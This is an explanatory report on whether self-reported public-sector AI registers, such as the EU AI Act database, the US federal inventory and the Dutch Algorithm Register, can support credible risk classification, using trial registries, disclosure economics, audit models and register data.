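# Can self-reported AI registers support credible risk classification?

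## AI registers, trial registries and what a credible risk tier requires

An AI register is a structured list of the AI or algorithmic systems that public authorities use, which some governments call an inventory or a repository. Each entry covers one system and usually gives its name, its purpose, the organisation responsible for it and whether it is in use yet. In most schemes the entries are self-reported, meaning that the organisation that builds or uses the system writes the entry and nobody outside checks it before publication. Several laws also let that organisation decide the system's risk tier, the category (high-risk or minimal-risk, for example) that determines which legal duties apply. A regulator choosing where to inspect, or a person wondering whether a scoring tool affected a benefit claim, then depends on an interested party's judgement of its own system.

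Medicine has had comparable registers, called trial registries, since 2000. Sponsors use these public databases to record clinical trials before they start and, under some laws, to report the results afterwards. Researchers have spent two decades counting the trials that were never registered, the fields that sponsors left blank and the entries that changed without notice. AI registers are too new to have been studied for that long.

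### From two cities to a planned EU database

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) trace the registers that followed in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* The United Kingdom introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024, and the Netherlands launched a national register in December 2022. By 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, had mapped 69 active repositories worldwide. Canada now has a federal AI register. A December 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to inventory their AI uses, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law.

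The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets common rules for AI across the Union, provides for a public database of high-risk systems, which has yet to launch. Providers will enter their own systems, and public authorities will record their use of them. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a non-public section.

National registers differ widely in size. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, counted 3,611 records in the US inventory, 1,507 in the Dutch register and 133 in the British one. They warn against treating such lists as censuses. Reporting rules limit what each list covers. As of early 2026, Dutch public bodies were still publishing voluntarily, and the Dutch government's *About the Algorithm Register* describes the register as incomplete and the legal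 obligation as coming. US agencies must list uses that are in development, in pilots, in operation or recently retired, but the Department of Defense, the intelligence community and most basic and applied research are exempt. Small changes in such rules can change the totals substantially. NASA's listed uses rose from 18 in 2024 to 425 in 2025, which its spokeswoman attributed to broader reporting, with no major change in actual use, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article in the trade publication FedScoop.

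The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) runs the American reporting exercise. Under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), each agency submits its entries through an online form and then posts the publishable ones on its own website. OMB works with agencies to review the submissions against its list of required fields, a check better suited to catching missing answers than wrong ones.

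The Dutch government hopes that citizens, organisations and the media will read its register, but the actual audience is narrower. Peljto and colleagues describe a 2024 study by the researcher Nieuwenhuizen, in which Dutch oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs found the published information of limited use. The study also found that filling in an entry helped civil servants by making them think about whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. Civil servants can benefit in this way even if the entry is wrong, so the benefit does not show that registers can support risk tiers accurate enough for outsiders to rely on.

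### How each scheme assigns a tier

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI in products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The second, which matters more for public registers, covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, access to public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A system with a listed use is high-risk by default.

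Article 6(3) then allows an exception. An Annex III system drops out of the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The text, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives four conditions, any one of which is enough:

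- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

A system that profiles people always remains high-risk. The provider, meaning the company or authority that develops the system or has it developed and puts its own name on it, applies these conditions itself, and no authority approves the result in advance. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, register the system, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. A program that converts job applications to a common format might well qualify for the exception.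 One that profiles and ranks the applicants could not, but if its provider wrongly claimed the exception, the public would find out only if somebody checked.

The European Commission proposed dropping that registration duty for systems that providers had themselves exempted, but the proposal failed in the legislative process, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps the duty and calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". However, it no longer requires providers of exempted systems to supply a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or a list of the member states where the system is available. A reader of the database will therefore see which condition a provider invoked but not the reasoning, which stays in the provider's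 files unless an authority asks for it.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. Article 6 is among the postponed provisions, so the self-exemption and the registration that goes with it also start on 2 December 2027. Systems on the market before the rules apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. (A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.) The full European regime could therefore be more than three years away for most of the systems in public registers.

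In the United States, agencies assign the risk tier by answering one multiple-choice question about whether a use is "high-impact". Until 2025 they labelled riskier uses "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes how the current administration merged the two categories. A use is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies can also answer that a use is presumed high-impact but that they have determined it is not, as they did for 110 uses in 2025. OMB asks about testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals only for deployed uses that the agency itself has called high-impact, so answering "no" shortens the rest of the entry.

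The Dutch guidance sorts algorithms into categories A to D, with high-risk AI systems in category A, and the organisation that publishes the entry chooses the category. California's Assembly Bill 302, a 2023 law, ordered the state's Department of Technology to inventory every "high-risk automated decision system" in state agencies. The law defines these as systems that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on housing, employment, credit or health care. Agencies apply this definition to their own systems and report the results.

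Much of the room for judgement lies in how much a system must influence a decision to count as high-risk. California's "assist" test is easy to meet, the American federal "principal basis" test is hard to meet, and the EU's "materially influencing" falls somewhere between. A tool that ranks benefit claims for closer review, while an official makes each final decision, could be high-risk under California's test but not under the federal one, even if everyone agreed on the facts. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, told FedScoop that she found the federal test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is the principal basis for a decision, and that it would be much easier to tell whether it forms part of the decision process. A test that is hard to apply also makes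 it harder to show that an agency applied it wrongly, which weakens the credibility of the classification.

### Trial registries

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry run by the National Library of Medicine, opened in 2000 to help patients with serious illnesses find trials of experimental drugs. Registration became widespread after medical journals required it for publication. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would consider trials starting after 1 July 2005 only if the sponsor had registered them before the first patient enrolled.

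Legal duties came next. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) describes them from the perspective of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 widened the registry's scope and required sponsors of certain trials to post results. A detailed rule followed and has been in force since 18 January 2017. The "responsible party", normally the sponsor, must register the trial and submit summary results, generally within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. Sponsors seeking approval of a new product or a new use can submit results up to two years after that date. When the FDA suspects a breach, it sends a preliminary notice, then a formal one.

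These duties do not apply to most of the more than 500,000 studies that ClinicalTrials.gov held in July 2024. The exempt studies include observational studies, phase 1 drug trials (the first small safety tests in people) and feasibility studies of medical devices. A preliminary FDA analysis estimated that the law covered less than 15% of the studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023. The FDA has to gather evidence that the law covers a trial before it can enforce these duties. So trial registration, too, requires first determining which duties apply.

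Trial registries are an apt comparison for AI registers for three main reasons. In both, the interested party writes the entry. Entries are mostly public, so outsiders can test them. And the law requires at least some organisations to report, so researchers can study what happened when they did not. Trial registries also have a well-studied form of evasion called outcome switching, in which researchers report a trial on measures other than those they registered in advance, without disclosing the change. An agency does something similar when it relabels a system between two releases of a register without disclosing it.

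An important limit of the comparison with trial registries is that a trial has fixed points that researchers can check the registry entry against. An ethics committee approves a written protocol, the trial starts on the day the first participant enrols, and there is usually a paper at the end. These points are dated, and the sponsor cannot easily rewrite them. An AI system has no such sequence. A vendor updates the model, a pilot spreads from one office to the next, and a product that drafts letters in one department sorts claims in another. Some administrative documents might serve the same purpose. American agencies, for example, state whether a use has an authority to operate, the security approval that federal information systems need. But as Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, that approval can belong to a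 larger system, in which case it does not show whether anyone reviewed the AI itself.

The 2007 law's coverage of a trial depends largely on facts such as the trial's phase and the type of product, while an AI system's risk classification depends on a forecast of its effects and on how much weight officials give its output. The trial evidence should therefore apply fairly well to missing entries, blank fields and enforcement in AI registers, but much less well to the accuracy of a risk tier.

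### Five tests of credibility

A risk tier in a register is credible if people with no particular reason to trust its author can still rely on it. This depends on five properties of the register.

*Coverage* is the share of eligible systems that a register actually lists. Nobody can calculate it from the register alone, because the register doesn't show how many systems are missing. It also depends on the definition of AI. Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude linear and logistic regression from the AI Act's definition, though a regression can be used to score benefit claimants. Das and Guha compared the 133 British records with 135 UK records in Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection, and could confirm only six systems on both lists. Different names and definitions must hide some matches, but neither list seems complete. Uneven coverage is the worst case for risk tiers. Early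 critics of the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers, cited by Peljto and colleagues, complained that the cities had listed mostly uncontentious uses and left out sensitive fields such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

*Completeness* is the share of an entry's fields that hold usable content. Information can be missing because the register never asks for it (a structural omission) or because the organisation left a field blank (a reporting omission). Only reporting omissions lower the completion rate, so the rate alone is a poor guide to how much information is missing. In Das and Guha's comparison of 23 possible fields, Argentina's register had five, all filled in for every entry, while the American inventory had 21, with an average completion of 55%.

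*Accuracy of the tier* means that the tier in the entry is the one the rules require. The error that matters most for public protection is under-classification, which is giving a system a lower tier than the rules require, by mistake or on purpose. A complete entry can still be under-classified. Detecting this requires someone other than the reporting organisation to classify the same system. Even that check is fallible, because two honest assessors may disagree when the test is as loose as "principal basis".

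*Stability over time* requires that a tier change only when the system, its use or the rules have changed, and that a reader can see which. Das and colleagues linked entries across the American releases, matching them by title and description because the 2024 file had no identifiers. They found that 44 of the 272 uses labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 were no longer in the top category in 2025. Some of these changes may be correct, since the rules changed between the two releases, but most of them came with no reason or with a stock sentence.

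*Consequences for a false entry* depend on verification, a check of the entry against evidence that its author does not control, because an error has to be found before anyone can penalise it. The AI Act backs its duties with fines, while OMB's reporting guidance sets deadlines but no penalty for a wrong label.

An invented example shows how the tests interact. Suppose a government uses 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are truly high-risk. Its register lists 60% of the ordinary systems and 30% of the high-risk ones. Half of the listed high-risk systems have the correct label, and no ordinary system has the high-risk label.

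| | In use | In the register | Labelled high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly high-risk | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| Other systems | 900 | 540 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 570 | 15 |

A reader sees 15 high-risk systems among 570 entries, or 2.6%. The true share is 10%. Both faults contribute about equally: with perfect labels and the same gaps in coverage the register would show 30 in 570, or 5.3%, and with the same poor labels but 60% coverage of both groups it would show 30 in 600, or 5%. In general, if *p* is the true share of high-risk systems, *h* and *o* the coverage of high-risk and other systems, and *a* the share of listed high-risk systems with the right label, the register shows

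*pha* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*o*).

With the numbers above, that is 0.015 / 0.57, or 2.6%. A reader sees only this result, which many different combinations of the four quantities could produce. Scaling *h* and *o* by the same factor changes the size of the register but not the 2.6%, so a register can grow for years without giving a more accurate picture of risk.

Ordinary quality checks would miss most of this. Every field in all 570 entries could be filled in, and 555 of the labels (97%) are correct, yet half of the high-risk systems in the register are labelled wrongly. An inspector who drew 100 entries at random would find two or three under-classified systems on average, and could not find the 70 high-risk systems missing from the register. Those appear only in other records, such as contracts, budgets or complaints.

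A plausible total does not show that the labels are correct either. If agencies had wrongly labelled 42 ordinary systems high-risk, the register would show 57 high-risk systems out of 570. That matches the true rate of 10%, but nearly three quarters of the high-risk labels would be wrong. Comparisons between years can also mislead. Suppose agencies list 60 of the 100 high-risk systems the next year instead of 30, and still label half of them correctly. The register's high-risk count would double from 15 to 30, even though the government had neither bought nor switched off any high-risk systems.

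## Incentives to report a system's risk truthfully

An organisation that enters its system's risk tier in a register knows more about the system than any reader does, and a higher tier usually costs it money. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Economists have long studied this kind of disclosure, and what the better-informed party says depends mostly on whether anyone can check it afterwards.

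### Statements that a reader can check

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples after the sale, so the seller cannot lie, but he can be vague. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label holds no apples. Vagueness gains the seller nothing, so he gives the true number. Economists call this unravelling. Sellers with good boxes disclose first, then those with middling ones, until only the worst have any reason to stay silent.

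Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

If registers worked this way, readers would treat every blank field as the worst possible answer, and organisations would hurry to fill the fields in. But registers mostly lack the conditions this requires. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and he himself describes this assumption as extreme. A register's reader can see a blank field but can't tell when a system has been left out. Scepticism must also harm the organisation that stays silent. A sceptical apple buyer pays less, but a sceptical benefit claimant cannot take the claim to another agency. A regulator could make it a rule to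 treat any system with a blank risk tier as high-risk. The AI Act's default for Annex III systems has a similar effect.

A risk tier is also harder to check than a count of apples. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which any third party can confirm, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A contract number or launch date in a register is like the diamond's weight. A risk tier is closer to the doctor's claim, partly because the AI Act's criteria are often abstract. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) also explains that the provider has to assess the concrete probability of significant harm.

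Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the available facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. An open description field in a register lets an agency select facts in the same way, whereas a question about one particular fact does not. Grossman shows that when nobody can verify a product's quality, the seller can still offer a guarantee against an event that everybody can see, such as a breakdown. An agency that claims a low risk tier could similarly promise redress if an ombudsman later finds that the system effectively decided people's cases.

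### Statements that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender whose report the receiver cannot verify. They found that the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, and that under some further assumptions the receiver does better as the two parties' interests converge.

A small invented example shows what this could do to risk tiers. Suppose a system's true risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a regulator sets its scrutiny to the average risk of the systems that carry a given label. The organisation wants scrutiny slightly below the true risk, by an amount *b*, and dislikes deviations from that level in either direction equally. It can choose a "lower" or a "higher" label. If *x* is the risk at which it is indifferent between them, scrutiny will be *x*/2 for the lower label and (1 + *x*)/2 for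 the higher one. The organisation's preferred level at that point, *x* − *b*, must lie halfway between the two, which gives

*x* = ½ + 2*b*.

With identical interests, the dividing line falls at 0.5. With *b* at 0.1, it moves to 0.7, so the lower label covers everything from trivial systems to fairly serious ones. With *b* at 0.25, it reaches 1 and every system gets the lower label. A finer scale would not help, because with *b* at 0.1 organisations would never use a third label. The regulator in this example knows how organisations choose and adjusts its scrutiny, so it is not misled, but a member of the public who takes "lower" at face value can be.

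### Where to spend the audits

An audit lets others check a claim they otherwise couldn't, but it costs money. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied when an audit is worth its cost. In his model, one person has an uncertain income that the other can observe only through a costly audit, and the two agree in advance on payments and when to audit. Without an audit, the payment must be a fixed sum, because otherwise the better-informed person would always report whatever income made it smallest. Audits are worth their cost only when income is low and that person asks to pay less than the fixed sum. Similarly, insurers investigate when a customer files a claim, and creditors inspect a firm's books when it defaults.

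In a register, the duties of the higher tier correspond to the fixed sum, and a claimed exemption corresponds to the request to pay less. An authority should therefore concentrate its checks on entries where an agency claims an exemption from the higher tier. In the 2025 US inventory, these would include the 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact but determined were not, few enough for an inspector to look at every one. However, these checks could miss an agency that never admits the presumption applies, because its entry looks like any other. Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than audits under a fixed rule, so an authority could add a random sample of ordinary entries.

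Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, explain why someone would report their own breach. A person who confesses is sure to pay a penalty, *r*. A person who keeps quiet is examined with probability *p* and pays a larger penalty, *s*, if the examination uncovers the breach. Someone who cares only about the average penalty will confess if *r* is no greater than *ps*. The authority saves money because it does not need to examine people who confess.

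### When the truth is the cheaper choice

The same comparison applies to a risk tier. Let *C* be the extra cost of the higher tier and *F* the penalty for wrongly claiming the lower one. (Here *p* is the chance of detection, not the share of high-risk systems as in the earlier example.) An organisation that reports truthfully pays *C*. One that under-classifies pays *F* with probability *p*, or *pF* on average. Truthful reporting is cheaper when

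*pF* > *C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/*F*.

Suppose that reporting too low a tier saves an organisation *C* = 200,000 euros and the fine *F* is 15 million euros. The probability of detection *p* must then exceed *C*/*F*, so an authority would need to catch more than one in 75 wrong tiers, or about 1.3%. If *F* is only 100,000 euros, *C*/*F* is 2 and no audit rate is enough, because the organisation would save money even if it paid the fine every time.

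This assumes that an organisation caught by the authority keeps what it saved. If the authority also makes it pay the full cost of the higher tier, under-classification costs *p*(*F* + *C*) on average, and the threshold falls to *C*/(*F* + *C*). The difference is negligible for large fines but matters for small ones, as the figures for *C* = 200,000 euros show.

| Penalty *F* (euros) | Minimum *p* if the organisation keeps its saving | Minimum *p* if it must also pay *C* |
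|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1 million | 20% | 17% |
| 250,000 | 80% | 44% |
| 100,000 | none is enough | 67% |

*F* should be the fine an organisation expects, which may be far below the legal maximum. Yew and colleagues compare compliance costs with the AI Act's top fines of €35 million or 7% of global revenue, but those apply to prohibited practices. If the usual fine for reporting the wrong tier were 1% of a €15 million maximum, it would be €150,000, less than the cost of compliance in the example.

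An inspection detects a wrong tier only if the inspector recognises that it is wrong. Kaplow and Shavell allow for such errors. If inspectors recognise only half of the wrong tiers they examine, they have to examine twice as many entries, or 2.7% in the 15 million case. Errors in the other direction can cause over-classification. If inspectors examine 10% of entries and wrongly penalise a fifth of the correct low-tier ones, then at a fine of 15 million an honest low-tier entry costs 300,000 euros on average. Its author would do better to accept the higher tier for 200,000.

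The condition also applies when an organisation finds its own mistake. With *p* at 2% and *F* at 15 million, staying silent costs 300,000 euros on average. Correcting the entry costs 200,000 to meet the new duties, plus any fine for the admission, so a fine above 100,000 would discourage the correction. Kaplow and Shavell observe that the law often reduces penalties only modestly for those who admit a breach, even where detection is far from certain.

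### Public bodies that nobody can fine

The penalty *F* may be zero for a public body. The AI Act lets each member state decide to what extent it fines its own authorities, and OMB sets no penalty for a wrong label. If *F* is zero, *pF* is zero at any audit rate, and even a modest *C* exceeds it. A fine on a public body is a weak deterrent in any case, because it moves money from one public budget to another.

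Other consequences can replace a fine. A regulator could suspend the system, a court could annul decisions that relied on it, or a parliament could withhold funds. If suspension would cost an agency 1 million euros in extra staff time, *F* is 1 million and the threshold is 20%, as in the table. Suspension works as a penalty only if somebody has the power to suspend the system and is willing to do so.

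The official who chooses the tier may also have different incentives from the agency. Choosing the higher tier can mean weeks of paperwork and delay a project that a minister wants, while the consequences of choosing the wrong tier may fall on a successor. So an agency could face a large *F* and still publish wrong tiers.

### Three causes of a wrong tier

The condition applies to an organisation that knows the right tier and chooses whether to report it. But organisations can also report the wrong tier because they misunderstand the rule or don't know that a product contains AI, and penalties do less to prevent these mistakes.

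A firm can act strategically without lying. Yew and colleagues use the term "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, a firm might add a human reviewer at the end of an automated process and argue that the system no longer acts autonomously, even though people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice. Their precedents include a 2001 Chrysler designed to count as a light truck and so escape the stricter environmental rules for passenger cars. They offer most of their AI examples as hypotheses, because the Act was too new for much avoidance to have been documented. A larger *F* does little against this conduct, since there may be no breach to punish. Lawmakers would have to narrow the exceptions instead.

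*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) provides the best evidence that practitioners can be honestly confused about how to classify a system's risk. The researchers gave 78 practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees an online tool that turned the AI Act's risk categories into a series of questions. They watched 11 classify their own AI projects and let the other 67 work alone. The observed group struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component", the second of which EU machinery law defines differently. When asked about prohibited practices, several thought about how somebody might misuse their system rather than its intended use. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of these named the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment.

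The study measured how difficult classification was, not how often it was wrong. Still, these employees were answering researchers and had little to gain from a low tier, which suggests that the rules themselves caused much of the difficulty. Official guidance has not settled the matter, as the Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

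An office that doesn't know a product contains AI most closely resembles Kaplow and Shavell's example of a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. The office might renew the licence for its document software and receive a new version that sorts incoming letters by urgency, without anyone there having made a decision about risk. A penalty might prompt the office to ask its suppliers whether their products contain AI, but a penalty that applied only to knowing breaches would give it a reason not to ask.

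Each cause should leave a different pattern in register data.

| Cause | Pattern to expect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic choice | Nearly all errors are towards the lower tier. They are most common where the higher tier costs most, and they decline when checks or penalties increase. | More checks, larger penalties, narrower exceptions |
| Honest confusion | Errors go in both directions and cluster around particular terms. Independent assessors disagree about the same systems, and errors decline after new guidance. | Clearer rules, worked examples, expert help |
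| Not knowing that a product contains AI | Systems are missing or appear late, often after a contract review. One office lists a product that another office uses without listing it, and bought software is less well covered than software built in-house. | Disclosure by suppliers, checks at purchase |

The direction of the errors alone cannot identify their cause, because different causes can produce the same pattern. For example, strategic choice could explain why 44 American uses left the top category, but so could the change in the rules. Confused officials who answer "no" whenever they are unsure would also produce one-sided errors. Confusion and self-interest can also combine, because an official who expects extra work from a "yes" has little reason to ask a lawyer whether "no" is right. Better evidence would come from comparing similar systems that face different compliance burdens, or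 the same organisations before and after a change in enforcement.

### Duty, reputation and the limits of the model

An obvious reply is that many officials would report truthfully whatever the audit rate. They may feel a duty to do so, or they may fear embarrassment. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* brings the first motive into the economic theory by giving the sender a cost for misstating the facts. In the condition above, let *L* be the personal cost of making a false entry and *R* the damage to reputation if somebody exposes it. Truthful reporting is then cheaper when

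*L* + *p*(*F* + *R*) > *C*.

If there is no fine, *C* is 200,000 euros, *L* is 50,000 euros and *R* is 500,000 euros, then *p* would have to exceed 30%. If *L* is greater than *C*, no audits are needed. So a register without penalties can still contain many accurate tiers, particularly where the higher tier costs little.

A sense of duty probably makes officials more accurate about plain facts than about the tier. An official who would never invent a launch date may sincerely answer "no" to whether a system is the "principal basis" for a decision, because the phrase can be read in the agency's favor. Concern for reputation can also discourage truthful reporting, since an agency that lists many high-risk systems may attract more criticism than one that lists few, which in effect raises *C*. Readers cannot tell which entries came from conscientious officials, and the wrong entries will tend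 to be those where the higher tier is most burdensome.

The model also leaves out much of how enforcement works. In their account of the theory of law enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell treat repeat offenders, corruption, social norms, principal-agent relationships and imperfect knowledge of penalties as extensions of the basic theory. Inspectors have their own incentives, which experiments on auditors have tested. A system can also move into a higher tier after its owner has honestly reported a lower one, so a single calculation at registration is not enough. The *p* in the condition is the organisation's estimate of the chance of detection. Before an authority's first inspections, that estimate is a guess, and an organisation that guesses too low will under-classify even if the true rate would have deterred it.

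## What AI register entries contain and leave blank

If a higher risk tier costs an organisation money, a sceptical reader will want the parts of an entry that could show its tier is too low: the risks, the legal basis, any outside evaluation and the route of appeal. Research teams that have read the entries report that these parts are usually missing. Much of the gap exists because most registers have no fields for them.

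In the widest study, Das and Guha gathered 8,368 records covering 72 countries in the summer of 2026. They found 17 national sources but could not get usable data from those of Australia, China and India. They combined the other 14 with two international collections, Public Sector Tech Watch and a joint list from the Policy Innovation Lab and the US Agency for International Development. The study reports 17 instruments, but its 120 pairwise comparisons imply 16. It did not cover registers run by a single city or agency.

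To compare registers with different columns, Das and Guha sorted the columns by meaning into 23 common fields. For example, "human review required" and "human involved in the final decision" both count as human involvement. Some merging is unavoidable, but it hides a difference that matters when assigning a risk tier, since a person who reviews a sample of outputs has much less influence over the outcome than one who makes each decision.

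### Fields that registers leave out

All 16 instruments give a system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Few have fields that would help a reader judge the system's risk tier.

| Field | Instruments that have it |
|---|---|
| System name; responsible organisation | 16 |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description; stage (in development, in use, retired) | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, United States) |
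| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, United States) |
| Appeal mechanism | 1 (United States) |

Thirteen of the 16 registers have no field for legal basis, risks, external evaluation or appeals. The other three have some of these fields, but the American inventory lacks legal basis, the French register lacks risks and appeals, and the Dutch register lacks external evaluation and appeals.

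These omissions are structural, so an official cannot fix them by writing an entry more carefully. If every register had all 23 fields, there would be 368 combinations of register and field. Das and Guha found 187, so the registers leave out about half of the possible fields by design.

Some records also leave fields blank. Of the 187 combinations, 115 were filled in for every record, while 24 were filled in for fewer than half. The American inventory had the lowest average completion, while Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore all had 100%. The ranking reverses if one counts the number of filled-in fields instead. An American entry has on average about 11 or 12 of the 23 fields filled in (54.9% of 21), a Singaporean entry has eight and an Argentine entry five.

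Completion rates are a poor target for a government that wants a better register. Suppose agencies always fill in a register's eight descriptive fields and never its two fields on risk and appeals. The completion rate is 80%. The government could raise it to 100% by deleting the two empty fields or letting agencies write "not applicable" in them, but readers would learn nothing more.

A blank can also result from the risk tier itself. If a US agency wrongly labels a use as not high-impact, it no longer has to answer the questions about testing and appeals. The rules allow those blanks, so the entry looks like one for a harmless tool, and readers lose the answers that might have alerted them to the error.

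Registers have not been growing more alike. Das and Guha measured the similarity of two registers by dividing the number of fields they share by the number that appear in either, and the average was 0.53. Pairs adopted within two years of each other scored 0.54 and other pairs 0.50, a difference small enough to be chance. The registers also list systems at different stages, with 91% of Dutch entries describing systems in operation and 45% of American entries describing systems still in development. These differences make it hard to compare counts of high-risk systems between countries, even if the labels are right.

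### Two lists of the same country

To study coverage, Das and Guha compared national registers with the international collections' records for the same countries. They used titles, organisation names, web links, dates and similar descriptions to find 490 possible matches, then checked them by hand and confirmed 81. Norway had the greatest overlap, with 48 systems on both lists. The Netherlands had nine, although its register is more than eight times as long as Norway's.

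Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond from this kind of overlap. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the sizes of the two catches and *m* for the number of marked fish in the second, the estimated total is

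*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

It is tempting to apply the formula to registers, with the national register as the first catch and the international collection as the second. Das and Guha do not do so, but their counts for the four countries that Public Sector Tech Watch also covers give these results:

| Country | National register | Public Sector Tech Watch | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
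| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 242 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 565 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | about 3,000 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | about 28,000 |

The Norwegian figure is believable and would mean that the national register covers about 74% of the country's systems. The Dutch figure would mean that the longest register in Europe covers only about 5% of the country's systems, and that Dutch public bodies run over a hundred times as many AI systems as Norwegian ones. Nothing suggests that this is true. The formula assumes that both lists draw on the same set of systems, that every system on both lists is recognized as a match, and that being on one list does not affect a system's chance of being on the other. The Dutch lists clearly violate the first assumption and probably the second.

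The Dutch register includes many kinds of algorithms, including one that compares lists of benefit claimants with other government databases. Das and Guha took only records with AI as the main technology from Public Sector Tech Watch, so many Dutch entries could never have appeared on the second list. If only 150 of the 1,507 Dutch entries fitted the narrower definition and the nine matches stayed the same, the estimate would fall to 2,800.

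Missed matches have a similar effect, which is strongest where few matches were found. Five more matches would cut the Dutch estimate from 28,000 to about 18,000, but the Norwegian one only from 242 to about 220. Das and Guha present their overlap as a verified minimum.

Breaches of the third assumption instead make the estimate too low. If the same enthusiastic officials report to both lists, the lists overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimated total. There is some sign of this in Norway, where pilots made up 69% of the Public Sector Tech Watch records that were also in the national register and 35% of those that were not. So even the plausible figure of 242 may be an underestimate. Systems that agencies prefer to keep quiet are likely to be on neither list, and adding more voluntary lists would not bring them into the estimate.

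### The Dutch, German and Canadian registers

Studies of single registers can examine entries in more detail, and the Dutch register has received the most attention. In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people who build or use Dutch registers, analysed 33 policy documents, and found that public organisations disclose information selectively. Peljto and colleagues cite that research as showing that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment and that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

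The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that the register grew from 1,034 entries in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026. By then, 195 of the 342 municipalities had published at least one entry. Of the other 147 (43%), 89 had joined without publishing, including sizeable cities such as Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht, and 58 had not joined. Amsterdam had 69 entries, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43, while most of the other municipalities that had published had fewer than ten. Coverage also depended on the type of body. Eleven of the 12 provinces had published entries, compared with two of the 25 regional public health services.

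The Dutch Interior Ministry wants 1,600 entries by the end of 2026, according to *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (Digital Government, 2026), a Dutch government article. Because the target counts only the number of entries, an agency can help meet it by listing ten harmless tools and omitting a controversial one. The ministry has also asked the government's internal audit service to study how consistently organisations complete their entries, which should be more informative than the total.

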